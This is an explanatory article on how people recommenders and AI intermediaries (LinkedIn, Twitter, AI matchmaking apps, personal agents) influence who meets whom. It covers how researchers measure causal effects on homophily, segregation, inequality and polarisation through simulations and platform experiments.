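# How AI systems influence which people meet, and how that influence can be detected and audited

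## How software comes to suggest whom people meet

A people recommender is an algorithm that suggests people to connect with. LinkedIn's People You May Know proposes professional contacts, Facebook proposes friends, and Twitter (now X) began proposing accounts to follow in 2010. Dating services propose partners. Newer AI systems interview people, draft their messages and run errands for them, which can also affect who gets to know whom. The term AI intermediary covers any AI system, including these, that stands between people and affects whether they meet or stay in touch.

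Companies have a commercial reason to build people recommenders. Twitter engineers Gupta, Goel and colleagues wrote in *WTF* (2013) that helping users discover connections was an important way to sustain and grow the service. Before Twitter had a recommender, users had to put together an interesting timeline by themselves, and people inside and outside the company saw this as a serious gap because LinkedIn and Facebook already offered something comparable. Three engineers started work in the spring of 2010 and launched Who to Follow that summer. By early 2013 Twitter had 200 million users, and the engineers credited the feature with creating millions of connections a day. Much of the difficulty in measuring this kind of influence is working out how many of those people would have found each other anyway.

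### Six people and seven friendships

Network researchers represent people as points and the ties between them as lines. A tie may be a friendship, a professional connection or one person following another. Some ties require both people's consent, such as a Facebook friendship, but a Twitter user can follow someone who never follows back. Gupta and colleagues thought "interest graph" was a better name for Twitter's network than "social graph", because most users follow people for what they post about, not because they know them.

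In a simple example, Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev are nurses at one hospital, and Ella and Farid teach at a school across town. Ana and Dev have never met, but both are friends with Ben and Chloe, who are friends with each other. Chloe is also friends with Ella, and Ella is friends with Farid. If each friendship is drawn as a line, the nurses form a square with one diagonal missing, between Ana and Dev.

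Six people make fifteen possible pairs, and in seven of those pairs both people have the same job. If friendships formed at random, a little under half would be between people with the same job. Here, six of the seven friendships are. Researchers call this tendency of similar people to be connected homophily. It can arise because people prefer others like themselves, or just because nurses spend their days among nurses.

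The friendship between Chloe and Ella is a weak tie, meaning a tie between people who share few contacts or seldom interact. Sociologists have long held that weak ties matter more than their closeness suggests, because they carry news, including job openings, from one circle to another. The nurses hear about the school only through Chloe. LinkedIn has measured the strength of a tie by taking everyone who knows at least one of the two people and calculating the fraction who know both. If the two share M contacts, and have D₁ and D₂ contacts in all, the strength is M / (D₁ + D₂ − M − 2), where subtracting 2 excludes the pair themselves. Ben has three friends and Chloe four, and they share Ana and Dev, so their friendship scores 2 / (3 + 4 − 2 − 2), or two thirds. Chloe and Ella have no friends in common, so their friendship scores zero.

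But so do Ella and Farid, who may well eat lunch together every day. A count of their conversations would classify their friendship as strong. The two measures can classify the same tie differently, so a study of weak ties can reach different results depending on which one it uses.

The simplest way for an algorithm to suggest a new friend is friend-of-friend recommendation, which suggests people connected to a user's existing contacts and lists those with the most shared contacts first. Suppose Ana's friends are Ben and Chloe. Dev knows both of them, Ella knows only Chloe, and Farid knows neither. The algorithm shows Ana Dev first, with two shared contacts, and Ella second, with one. It leaves Farid out because he has none.

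If Ana befriends Dev, and Ben already knows them both, that is triadic closure, the forming of a tie between two people who share a contact. This often happens without software. Ben might have invited them both to dinner, for example. A friend-of-friend recommender therefore tends to suggest people whom mutual friends were likely to introduce anyway, so it is hard to isolate the recommender's own effect.

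The new friendship also makes the network slightly more homophilous, with seven of the eight friendships now between colleagues. The algorithm had no data on anyone's job, but it counted shared contacts, and a nurse's contacts are mostly nurses. Twitter's engineers also used similarity deliberately. Gupta and colleagues distinguished accounts a user might be "interested in" from accounts "similar to" the user, since a sports fan may want to follow a sports channel without resembling it. They reasoned from homophily that similar users make good suggestions too.

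### From a pool of candidates to a new tie

A working recommender repeats this exercise for every member, usually with far more data than a count of shared contacts. Two hundred million users make about 20 quadrillion pairs, too many to examine one at a time, so the software first narrows the field to a manageable pool of candidates for each user. Friends of friends are an obvious source, and a random walk can find others. Starting from Ana, a program moves along one of her ties at random, perhaps to Chloe, then along one of Chloe's, and so on, returning to Ana every so often. After many such walks, the people it has visited most are those connected to Ana by many short routes. Gupta and colleagues built one of their algorithms on walks of this general kind. Whatever the method, the later steps cannot suggest anyone to Ana who is not in her pool.

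The software then scores each candidate. *Beyond Personalization* (Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2019) defines a recommender as a function that takes a user, an item and the records of past behaviour, and returns a number for ranking. A recommended person, unlike a film, also has preferences, and the paper calls a system reciprocal if it tries to suit both sides. It also counts the platform as a party with something to gain. Once the score includes the interests of the other person or the platform, the ranking is no longer a prediction of whom the user would like best. In 2019, the paper described designs in which a platform uses recommendations to pursue particular objectives of its own as among the least explored in research.

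The software ranks people by score, and companies can adjust the ranking with separate business rules, for instance to favour whatever earns more money. Who to Follow's engineers used the same system for Twitter's paid placements, called promoted products. Twitter showed its suggestions in a box at the left of its web page, among other places. Because such a box holds only a few names, a small difference in score can determine whether Ana ever sees a particular person suggested.

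On Twitter, a user's click is enough to form a tie, but on LinkedIn Ana has to send an invitation and Dev has to accept it. The software records the outcome in both cases. Engineers who use machine learning, as Twitter's were preparing to do in 2013, retrain the scoring model on these records, so past choices shape its predictions of future ones. The records show what Ana did when she saw Dev, but not what she would have done if she had seen Farid. Unless engineers sometimes suggest people whom the model scores low, they collect little data that could correct those scores.

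LinkedIn's People You May Know shows how much suggestions depend on the scoring step. In the second half of the 2010s, it combined predictions from three models: the chance that a member would invite a person to connect, the chance that the person would accept, and how much the two would engage with each other once connected. Engineers set a weight for each prediction. The number of shared connections was among the most important inputs.

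Suppose that Ana, Dev, Ella and Farid are on LinkedIn, and that Farid entered Ana's pool by some route other than shared contacts. The figures below and the rule that adds the weighted predictions together are invented. The growth weights are 0.5 for the invitation, 0.4 for acceptance and 0.1 for engagement. The engagement weights, in the same order, are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6.

| Candidate for Ana | Chance that Ana invites | Chance of acceptance | Expected engagement | Score with growth weights | Score with engagement weights |
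|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Ella | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Farid | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.58 |

With the growth weights, Ana sees Dev first and Farid last. Switching to the engagement weights puts Ella first and Dev last, although every prediction about the three people stays the same. If the box has room for only one name, the switch means that Ana meets a teacher instead of another nurse, and her network gains a weaker tie instead of a stronger one.

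The form of the rule also affects the ranking. Multiplying the three numbers is a natural way to estimate the average engagement from a suggestion, and it gives Ella 0.126, Dev 0.096 and Farid 0.032. Ella still ranks first, but Farid drops from a close second to a distant last because an invitation to him so rarely leads to a conversation.

No one at the company needs to have a view about Ana or Ella for this to happen. An engineer who raises the weight on engagement may be thinking only of a quarterly target, but the change affects suggestions for millions of members at once. LinkedIn has run experiments that randomly varied these components across its members.

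### Matchmakers that choose one person

People You May Know gives the member a list to pick from, but several dating services no longer offer one. On Known, an American app, an AI voice calls the user for an interview of about half an hour, according to Song (2026), in *AI Dating App*, relaying a report in the San Diego Union-Tribune. The questions cover jobs, hobbies, past relationships and religious views, and the software analyses hesitations, intonation and laughter along with the answers. The user also adds photographs. When the app finds a match, both people decide whether to meet, for a fee of 15 dollars. The app then sets the day, time and restaurant, and books the table. The two can write to each other directly only from the morning of the date.

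Known makes many of the decisions that people make for themselves on an ordinary dating app, where they look through many profiles, pick some, and exchange messages before agreeing to meet. Known's users can refuse a match, but they have no say over who else was available, and everything they know about the match before the date comes through the app.

Few outcomes are on record. South China Morning Post's *No more swiping?* (2026) describes three introductions. Erica Solberg, a 32-year-old in San Diego, told the newspaper that she might have rejected her first match on sight on Hinge, a conventional dating app. They had a lot in common, though nothing came of it. She talked to her second match for four hours and saw him again. Marie Lansley, 36, of San Francisco, waited weeks for a match, who came with a written summary of why they could be compatible. He was not her type, and she was not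 keen on paying to meet him. Three introductions are far too few to test the service's premise that a machine that has listened to someone for half an hour picks better matches than that person would.

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, is piloting a pared-down dating app called FirstDate for public officers aged 21 to 35, according to TechSpot's *Singapore is testing a dating app* (2026). Members answer questions about their interests, routines, values and preferences. In each cycle the service gives them one match, with a compatibility score, a brief introduction and a personal note, and they cannot browse other members. They have 72 hours to decide, and they receive each other's contact details only if both accept.

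FirstDate pairs people with the Gale–Shapley algorithm, long used in school admissions and in assigning young doctors to hospitals. In its textbook form, the algorithm matches people across two groups. Everyone in one group proposes to the person they rank highest in the other. Each person in the second group keeps the best proposal so far and rejects the rest, and those rejected propose to the next person on their list. The process ends when there are no more rejections. The resulting matches are stable, meaning that no two people would both prefer each other to the partners they got.

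The same preferences can produce more than one stable matching. Suppose Mei ranks Omar first and Nora ranks Raj first, while Omar prefers Nora and Raj prefers Mei. If the women propose, Mei gets Omar and Nora gets Raj. If the men propose, Omar gets Nora and Raj gets Mei. Both results are stable, but they have no couples in common, so the designer determines who meets whom by choosing which side proposes. FirstDate also has to guess members' rankings from their questionnaire answers, because members never see one another. The theorem does not cover this step, and the pairings can be no better than the guessed rankings. GovTech acknowledges that a compatibility score cannot predict chemistry.

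### Assistants that supply the words

People who use AI in their dating lives most often have a chatbot draft messages to potential matches and interpret the replies, rather than find matches for them, according to *AI chatbots hit the dating scene, becoming the lovelorn's modern-day Cyrano* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. One user, Lansley, switches between ChatGPT and Claude for help with opening lines. The makers of ChatGPT and Gemini advertise the chatbots' relationship advice on TikTok. Among dating apps, Hinge offers AI-powered conversation starters, and Tinder's Chemistry feature suggests profiles that suit a user's interests.

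A drafting assistant suggests words and tone and, when asked what a message means, interprets the other person's intentions. The user decides whether to send the draft and whether to believe the interpretation, while the recipient has no say over the assistant and may not know about it. Clara Sullivan, a 22-year-old student, told the AP that she would not reply to a potential partner if she knew that AI had written his messages. Mason Naung, 25, could see the use of AI for an icebreaker but would consider anything beyond the first exchanges a "small red flag". Dani Cohen, 27, would rather get an AI-written farewell than silence. These are only a handful of interviews, but they suggest that disclosure alone might change whether a conversation continues. Researchers have also tested in the laboratory whether suggested wording changes how two people take to each other, and those experiments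 are covered separately.

### Agents that act without a request

Personal agents are the newest kind of intermediary and the least like a matchmaker. OpenAI launched its version, Dots, on September 29, 2026. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reported at the launch that each dot has a browser and a separate computer in the cloud, connects to over 4,000 apps through plugins, and can be reached through ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams. It can keep working after its owner leaves, suggest or complete next steps, and ask for approval before sensitive actions. On December 2, OpenAI extended Dots to subscribers of its cheaper Plus plan. Plus users in the United States received the accompanying Wallet feature at the same time, and purchases through it need the user's approval, according to Ortiz (2026) in *Dots opens up*.

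A dot can do less when nobody has asked it for anything. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, reports that between conversations dots can review connected apps and run scheduled checks, but only with read-only access. On a software vendor's blog, Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, quotes OpenAI's example of an early tester whose dot found that he had forgotten to bill a client, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved it.

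Some of the chores OpenAI lists for Dots affect whom people meet, although it does not sell them for that purpose. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes one dot that spots a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helps rearrange the shifts, and another that keeps looking for leads as its owner's small business grows. The shifts determine which volunteers work together, and the leads determine which strangers get an email. OpenAI also calls dots "remarkably capable" and claims that they learn what matters to their owners, but these are the company's descriptions of its own product, not findings. Owners can veto what a dot proposes, but this does little to reveal the volunteers or customers it passed over. A dot also needs approval only from its owner, whereas FirstDate needs a yes from both members before they exchange details.

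Meta launched its own agent, Muse, on September 8, 2026, for people aged 18 and over (ABC News, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026). According to Constantin's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (2026), Muse books, buys and negotiates on the user's behalf, and Meta promises to keep its conversations away from advertising. In *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta claims that the agent is secure and private and that it "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas".

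Muse stands out here because of its owner, Meta, which already runs systems that recommend people to each other and carries private messages between those it has helped to connect. TechRadar's *Meta's Muse just slipped into some Instagram users DMs* reports that Meta has placed Muse inside some people's Instagram direct messages, where it draws on their activity. TechRadar lists memes, travel plans and meals as uses, but Meta can now suggest a friend, host the conversation that follows, and provide an assistant to one or both of the people in it.

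### Where influence can enter

An AI intermediary can influence a relationship through whom it suggests, how it presents that person, and how it shapes any contact that follows.

Proposal is the most consequential and the hardest for a user to notice. Ana can turn Dev down, but she can't tell that the software left out Farid, because nothing on her screen shows that he was a possibility. To detect the omission, someone would have to compare the people the software showed her with those it could have shown, and the company holds the second list.

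Presentation is easier to observe, since at least one person sees it. It includes the order of a list, a note that two people share eleven contacts, a compatibility score, and a paragraph like the one that came with Lansley's match. The software could describe the same man warmly or flatly, and give him a score of 91 or 64. Showing one match at a time is also presentation, and it makes it harder for a user to judge whether the praise is deserved, because there are no other matches to compare.

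After that, software influences people through drafts, reminders, interpretations and rules about who may write to whom and when. Known holds back direct messages until the morning of the date. FirstDate suggests activities to pairs to make a first meeting less awkward, and surveys members afterwards on whether they exchanged details and met. These rules need not involve AI. Bumble, a dating app that for years let only women send the first message to men, changed its policy in August 2026 to let men start conversations too, according to ABC News' *What to know about Bumble's 'women-first' messaging changes* (2026). Such a change can alter which matches turn into conversations without any change to the matching algorithm, so an auditor who examined only the suggestions would miss it.

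## What it means for an algorithm to cause a tie, and what simulations add

Suppose a platform records 200 new friendships in a week, and people made 100 of them by clicking a suggestion. Those 100 are attributed ties, meaning ties that formed after a recommendation, whether or not they would have formed anyway. Suppose 60 of the 100 pairs would have become friends regardless, perhaps because they had just started work on the same ward. The suggestions caused the other 40 friendships. Ten more friendships formed without a click but would not have formed without the algorithm. For example, Ana ignored a suggestion to add Dev, then recognised him in the hospital canteen and said hello. The algorithm therefore caused 50 ties in all.

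Attributed ties are therefore 50 per cent of the week's total, and caused ties are 25 per cent. In *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2023) cite a LinkedIn engineering page for the claim that algorithms account for more than half of links. If that figure comes from counting clicks, it is an attributed share, and the caused share could be far smaller.

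A looser rule would count every friendship that formed after one person's name appeared on the other's screen. It would pick up Ana and Dev, but also every pair of colleagues who were about to connect anyway when one saw the other's name. No counting rule can separate these cases, because the log doesn't record what people would have done without the suggestion.

New ties can also displace others. If Ana spends her Thursdays with Dev, she may never join the choir where she would have made a different friend. Suppose 15 of the 50 caused ties each displaced one other tie. Without the algorithm, the week would have produced 165 friendships, the 150 that formed anyway plus the 15 that were displaced. The algorithm therefore produced a net gain of only 35 friendships, but it changed whether 65 pairs of people became friends, counting both the 50 caused ties and the 15 displaced ones.

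### Two histories of one network

Measuring an effect like this means comparing two histories of the same network, one with the recommender and one without. Zhang and colleagues take any numerical measure m of a network, such as the number of friendships or the share of them between colleagues, and define the total effect at time T as

Effect(T) = m(R(T)) − m(N(T))

where R(T) is the network at time T if the recommender has run for some period, and N(T) is the network that would have grown without it. In the example above, with m as the number of new friendships, the total effect is 200 − 165 = 35.

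The effect can go on changing after a company switches the recommender off. If that happens at time S, the delayed effect at a later time T is

Delayed effect(T) = Effect(T) − Effect(S)

The delayed effect is the change in the gap between the two histories, which can differ from the change in the network itself. If the gap shrinks from 35 friendships to 20, the delayed effect is −15, even if both networks kept growing.

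Recommended ties also affect the ties that people form unprompted. Suppose the software introduces Ana, the nurse, to Farid, the teacher, who has no contacts in common with her. A year later Gita joins Farid's school, becomes his friend and meets Ana at his birthday party. The software never suggested Gita to Ana, so the platform doesn't attribute their tie to its algorithm, even though they met through a tie that the algorithm caused. Zhang and colleagues call a tie like Ana and Gita's mediated.

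To separate this indirect effect from the direct one, they add a third history, D(T), in which the recommender runs as before but newcomers cannot use recommended ties to find friends of friends. Gita therefore never reaches Ana through Farid. The direct effect is m(D(T)) − m(N(T)), the indirect effect is m(R(T)) − m(D(T)), and the two add up to the total effect. Researchers could not run the third history with real people, but they can simulate it by adding one rule.

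### How one user's suggestions reach another

Companies usually estimate the effect of a feature with an A/B test, in which they give the feature to a random half of their users and compare them with the other half. The comparison is sound if treating one person doesn't affect anyone else's outcome. When the feature recommends people to each other, treating one person usually does affect others, which statisticians call interference.

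Suppose Ana is in the half of the membership that sees friend suggestions and Farid is in the half that does not. Everyone makes five new friends a month unaided. Suggestions lead each member who sees them to start two more friendships, with people drawn at random from the whole membership. Since half the members each start two, every member also gains one friend on average from someone else's suggestions. Ana ends the month with eight new friends and Farid with six, so the test shows an effect of two. If everyone saw suggestions, each person would start two extra friendships and receive two, for a total of nine, compared with five without the recommender. The true total effect is therefore four. The test finds only half of it because Farid, who is supposed to represent life without the recommender, also gained a friend through it.

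The error can also go the other way. If Ana's new friends take up the evenings she would have spent getting to know Farid, he ends the month with fewer than five, so part of the difference between them is his loss.

The method does not suit some questions, such as how suggestions affect inequality between popular and unpopular members. That inequality is a property of the whole network, and a network in which half the people receive suggestions may not resemble one in which everyone does or one in which no one does, which are the two the researcher wants to compare.

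### Letting a simulated network grow

Zhang and colleagues used simulation because it supplies the missing histories. They built on the Jackson–Rogers model, in which each newcomer to a network meets some strangers and then some of those strangers' friends. Their version starts with two communities of 50 people. Each person has hidden traits, represented by numbers, and strangers are more likely to connect if their traits match. After meeting strangers, a newcomer considers friends of friends and has a 5 per cent chance of connecting with each.

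They added a third phase to this, "meeting recommendations", in which both newcomers and existing members receive suggestions and accept half of them. One recommender picks at random among friends of friends, and the other favours people with matching traits. The researchers ran each for periods of different lengths, then switched it off and let the network keep growing.

The trait-based recommender increased homophily and clustering (the tendency of a person's contacts to know each other). The friend-of-friend recommender lowered both. These effects faded after the recommenders were switched off, as the networks moved back towards the course they would have taken without them.

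Inequality, which Zhang and colleagues measured with the Gini coefficient, behaved differently. The coefficient is zero if everyone has the same number of contacts and close to one if a few people have nearly all of them. The trait-based recommender raised inequality throughout. Friend-of-friend suggestions lowered it while they ran, because they favoured popular people less than natural growth did. After they were switched off, inequality climbed steeply to well above its natural level. Older members kept the contacts the recommender had given them, while newcomers had no such help. As the older members became a shrinking share of the network, the gap between them and everyone else increased overall inequality.

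Friend-of-friend suggestions would therefore appear to make a network more equal if a researcher stopped measuring on the day they were switched off, but less equal if the researcher measured later. Much of the later rise in inequality depends on the assumption that people never lose contacts. When Zhang and colleagues made each person drop a random contact on accepting a new one, the delayed effect on inequality shrank.

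The recommenders also had large indirect effects. The longer a recommender had run, the larger the share of newcomers' friend-of-friend ties that were "mediated", meaning they depended on an earlier recommended tie. That share held steady after the recommender was switched off. About a third of the unmediated friend-of-friend ties crossed between the two communities. Among mediated ties, the proportion was lower under the trait-based recommender and higher under the friend-of-friend recommender, so the ties people formed without prompting continued the recommender's bias. When the researchers blocked mediated ties, the network returned to its natural course faster.

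They then tested the usual research methods against the known answer. Clustering was already falling in their network, so a before-and-after comparison made the fall caused by friend-of-friend suggestions look about twice as large as it was. The same comparison showed the trait-based recommender reducing clustering when it had actually increased it. Researchers have used before-and-after data to study the rise in follows on Twitter after Who to Follow appeared, so it matters how follows would have changed without the feature, which is unknown. Simulated A/B tests were no more accurate overall, even with corrections for interference. They overestimated the trait-based recommender's effect on homophily, underestimated the effect of friend-of-friend suggestions, and in most settings became less accurate over time.

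These results come from simulated people, with five runs per setting and very simple software. In particular, the friend-of-friend recommender did not rank people by shared contacts. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that ranked them using the Adamic–Adar index, which favours pairs who share many contacts, especially contacts who know few other people. With that version, clustering rose sharply instead of falling.

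In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms*, a 2025 simulation study, the effects of recommendations also built up over time. Over 50 steps, recommendations made the network denser and more clustered and shortened the paths between people, and the differences late in a run were about twice those early on. Some of the change may reflect having more ties of any kind, since recommendations increased the total number of ties.

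### More mixed than before, or less mixed than otherwise

Even with perfect data, two researchers can reach opposite conclusions about the same network if they compare it with different baselines. *On the Effect of Triadic Closure on Network Segregation* (Abebe, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) proves this for friend-of-friend ties.

In a hypothetical large town with as many nurses as teachers, friendships form by chance but more often within a profession. On average, people have three friends in their own profession and one in the other, so a quarter of all friendships are mixed. Ana, a nurse, has exactly three nurse friends and one teacher friend. If each of these four also has three friends in their own profession and one in the other, not counting Ana, her nurse friends lead to nine other nurses and three teachers, and her teacher friend leads to three other teachers and one nurse. If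 nobody appears twice, Ana has sixteen friends of friends, of whom six, or 37.5 per cent, are teachers. A new tie to a randomly chosen friend of a friend is therefore more likely to be mixed than the friendships she already has, because her teacher friend's friends are mostly teachers.

Friend-of-friend ties therefore make the town more mixed than it was in the starting network. But if Ana had met someone at random from the whole town, that person would have been a teacher half the time, so friend-of-friend ties leave the town more segregated than random introductions would. Abebe and colleagues proved that, in large networks of this kind, both results hold whenever people are more likely to be connected within their own group than across groups.

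Random introductions are a demanding standard, since few people choose their friends at random. If Ana would otherwise have kept making three nurse friends for every teacher, friend-of-friend suggestions also give her a more mixed set of new friends than she would have made without them. In this example, the suggestions mix the town more than people would by themselves if their unaided preference for their own profession is stronger than five to three, and less if it is weaker.

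In a version of the Jackson–Rogers model, Abebe and colleagues found a favourable result by both standards. Suppose there are two groups and each newcomer makes three ties within their own group and one outside it. In the long run, a quarter of ties are mixed. If each newcomer also connects with four friends of friends, three of them found through friends in the newcomer's own group, their formula gives a mixed share of a third. The share is still a third if newcomers make half as many ties of every kind, so the increase is not due to the larger number of ties.

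These results assume that every open triangle, meaning two unconnected people with a shared contact, is equally likely to close. Someone who shares three contacts with Ana therefore has three chances of being connected to her, compared with one for someone who shares a single contact. A recommender that always shows the person with the most shared contacts gives those contacts even more weight. In the example, ten of the sixteen routes from Ana to friends of friends lead to nurses and six lead to teachers, so the average nurse shares more contacts with her than the average teacher does. A strictly ranked list would probably consist mostly of nurses, and the mixing effect could disappear.

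### Whom the software makes visible

A suggestion also affects the person it names, who gains a chance of a new contact. Several research groups have used simulations to study whether minorities get their share of these chances.

In *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems*, Fabbri, Croci and colleagues (2021) began with real data on 500,000 users of Tuenti, a Spanish social network, and 2.8 million links, each representing one user posting on another's wall. They split the users by age into a 30 per cent minority and a majority, then altered the group sizes and the links to create four more networks. In each of 20 rounds, a fifth of the users received three suggestions each and accepted one on average. They defined a minority's exposure as the share of all suggestions that named one of its members.

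The minority's exposure was higher than its share of the population and rose from round to round when minority members mostly linked to each other, but was lower than that share when they mostly linked to the majority. A method modelled on Twitter's recommender and another based on collaborative filtering, which infers preferences from patterns in everybody's links, produced much larger disparities than Adamic–Adar or random friend-of-friend suggestions.

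A group's gain could still go to very few of its members, which an average for the group would not show. In a network with a small minority whose members mostly connected with each other, the two stronger recommenders gave the best-connected 1 per cent more than three quarters of the exposure within five rounds.

Ana-Andreea Stoica and colleagues at Columbia University studied a case in which the larger group, women, was at a disadvantage. Martineau (2018) reports in *How Social Networking Sites May Discriminate Against Women* that they collected data on 550,000 Instagram users before the service began suggesting friends of friends. Women made up 54 per cent of the sample. Men were 1.2 times as likely to like or comment on men's photos as on women's, while women favoured women's photos by a factor of only 1.1. Martineau gives a figure of 48 per cent for women with at least ten connections,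 compared with 36 and 30 per cent for women whom two simulated recommenders would suggest to at least ten people.

The same researchers also proved a result about growing networks, described in The Morning Paper's *Algorithmic glass ceiling in social networks* (2018). In their model, each newcomer belongs to a red minority or a blue majority. Newcomers choose a contact at random or copy someone else's choice, which favours people who are already popular. They always connect with someone of their own colour, but connect with someone of the other colour only with a fixed probability. Red members end up with a smaller share of ties than their share of the population. If some newcomers instead find contacts by a two-step random walk, as a simple recommender might, the red share of ties settles even lower.

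In that model, both colours favour their own equally, so the larger one has the advantage. On Instagram, men were the smaller group but favoured their own more strongly, which was enough to reverse the outcome. The Instagram figures are predictions about whom an algorithm would have suggested. They do not show that anyone accepted a suggestion or that women's audiences shrank.

In *Link recommendations*, Ferrara, Karimi and colleagues (2022) ran five recommenders for 30 rounds on simulated networks of 1,000 people, varying how strongly the minority and the majority each preferred to link to their own members. They measured the minority's visibility by counting its members in the top tenth of the network by PageRank, a score that is high for people followed by other high-scoring people. Four of the five recommenders reduced the minority's visibility more often than the majority's. When each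 group tended to link to the other, for example, the Twitter-style recommender, a friend-of-friend method and a random-walk method all pushed minority members down the ranking. In some of these networks, minority members also formed more links among themselves, so more links within a group do not guarantee visibility outside it.

All five recommenders increased clustering, and four concentrated followers on people who already had many. The fifth, Node2Vec, spread followers more evenly. It places each person on a kind of map according to their surroundings in the network and suggests people nearby. Only some recommenders therefore increase inequality, and a company could choose one that reduces it.

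### Simulated opinions

To study polarisation, researchers need a model of persuasion as well as a model of how ties form. In *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks*, Santos, Lelkes and Levin (2021) simulated people whose opinions responded to those of their contacts, while software connected people who shared many contacts. Nobody in the model chose friends by opinion, but opinions still polarised because the software's suggestions produced tight-knit communities whose members rarely heard from outsiders. In a version where some people move towards opponents they meet and others move away from them, connecting people with few shared contacts moderated opinions.

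Cinus, Minici and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization*, simulated each starting network with and without a recommender, so they measured something close to a total effect. Their networks had 400 people and about 5,500 links, and they ran 500 simulations for each setting. They measured echo chambers by the correlation (from −1 to 1) between a person's opinion and the average opinion of the people that person follows.

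Every recommender strengthened echo chambers when people in the same community mostly agreed at the start but the communities still had many links between them. Even under these conditions, the increases were often small. With one recommender based on random walks, the correlation rose by 0.02 under one model of persuasion and 0.08 under another. When the communities were already well separated, the effect was negligible, and some recommenders mixed them a little.

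Those figures assume that people who accept a suggestion drop one of their contacts at random, because attention is limited. When Cinus and colleagues had them drop contacts they disagreed with instead, the increases rose to 0.42 and 0.76. In these simulations, which contacts people dropped mattered far more than which ones the algorithm suggested. Nobody dropped contacts in the runs without a recommender, however, so the larger figures combine the effect of the software with that of people's own intolerance.

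In the simulations, using a small proportion of suggestions to recommend people with different opinions could also reverse the increase. Cinus and colleagues acknowledged that real users may be unlikely to follow such people.

Two simulations from 2026 examine the choice between matching people by opinion and matching them by shared contacts. Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues (2026), in *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*, gave each person an opinion x that can be positive or negative, with zero as neutral. After each round of suggestions it changes to

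0.99x + 0.1 × the average of tanh(0.3y) over the person's contacts

where y is a contact's opinion. The 0.99 makes people slowly lose interest in the topic, and the function tanh levels off for large values, which limits the influence of extremists. On any connected network that stays fixed or changes at random, these rules lead everyone to the same non-neutral view. If the simulation ends in disagreement, the recommender is responsible.

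Both kinds of matching produced polarisation when they were strong enough. Matching by opinion split the network into two camps of similar size, while matching by shared contacts left one dominant group and many small, isolated ones. The split by shared contacts occurred only when the chance of a suggestion rose more than proportionally with the number of shared contacts. This fits with Abebe and colleagues, who assumed that the chance was proportional to that number and found that friend-of-friend ties help to mix a network.

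Combining the two kinds worked better than either alone. When the recommender matched people strongly by opinion but gave some weight to shared contacts, without requiring many of them, the network stayed connected and opinions remained more moderate.

*How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* (2026) reports a similar result on fragmentation. It uses an adaptive voter model, in which people either adopt a contact's opinion or replace that contact with someone who agrees with them. The network ended up more polarised, and in many more pieces, when the replacement had to be a friend of a friend than when it could be anyone who shared the person's opinion.

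How far the simulation results apply to real opinions depends on the persuasion rules the researchers chose. *Consensus or conflict?*, a review of work on recommender systems and polarisation, found more evidence about what people are exposed to than about changes in their attitudes. The simulations are more informative about who becomes connected to whom than about what they come to believe.

### Who says yes

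These models differ a good deal in their rules for when people accept a suggestion and in their assumptions about older ties and natural growth.

| Study | Acceptance | Older ties | Ties formed without suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Half of all suggestions | People keep them | Yes |
| Fabbri and colleagues | About one suggestion in three | People keep them | No |
| Cinus and colleagues | More likely for higher-scoring suggestions | One ends at random | No |
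| Ferrara and colleagues | Every top suggestion | One ends at random | No |
| Dantas Franco and colleagues | Every suggestion | One ends at random | No |

Ferrara and colleagues defended universal acceptance by citing earlier findings that the acceptance rule makes little difference. Fabbri and colleagues compared users who always take the top suggestion, pick at random or favour the top of the list, and got similar results. Cinus and colleagues made some people more receptive than others, again with little change. But neither study varied how strongly people favour their own group or opinion when deciding whether to accept a suggestion, and that preference can matter a great deal.

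When Zhang and colleagues made people more likely to accept those with similar traits, homophily rose further under both of their recommenders. The clearest case of assumed preferences changing a model's result comes from two models of friend-of-friend ties. In the earlier model, by Asikainen and colleagues, people favour their own group whether they meet a stranger or a friend of a friend, and friend-of-friend ties increase homophily. Abebe and colleagues kept this preference for meetings between strangers but removed it for meetings between friends of friends. With that one change, friend-of-friend ties reduced segregation.

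The direction of the effect therefore depends on whether Ana, shown a nurse and a teacher who each share two contacts with her, is equally likely to accept either. Abebe and colleagues cite evidence from real networks that people close such triangles regardless of group. But people may respond differently to a stranger suggested by an algorithm than to one introduced by a mutual friend. A company that logs its suggestions and users' responses could check whether group affects which suggestions its own users accept.

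## Randomised experiments on working platforms

In a randomised experiment on a working platform, people decide whether to accept a suggestion, whereas in a simulation the researcher sets how often they do. Most published tests compare one version of a recommender with another, so they don't show what would have happened without a recommender.

### Weaker and stronger ties on LinkedIn

LinkedIn's engineers test changes to People You May Know on random groups of members. Researchers from LinkedIn, MIT, Harvard and Stanford analysed records from two rounds of these tests, in 2015 and 2019, to find out whether weak ties help people change jobs more than strong ties do. The first round involved over 4 million members and the second more than 16 million, according to a New York Times article carried by the NZ Herald.

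The engineers adjusted the scoring step, including the three predictions and their weights, and added new sources of data. In 2019 they compared seven new versions with a control version. The researchers called a tie weak if its strength, calculated from shared contacts, was below the median for LinkedIn. Two of the seven versions led members to form more weak ties than the control did, and two led them to form fewer. Some versions also raised or lowered the total number of new ties, while others changed only the mix of weak and strong ties.

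Members formed about 2 billion new connections during the 2019 tests, but nearly all of those connections would have formed under any version. The effect of a version is the difference between its members and the control group, which was less than one tie per member. The researchers' chart of these differences has a scale marked up to 0.6 of a tie for all connections, and up to 0.2 in either direction for weak ties.

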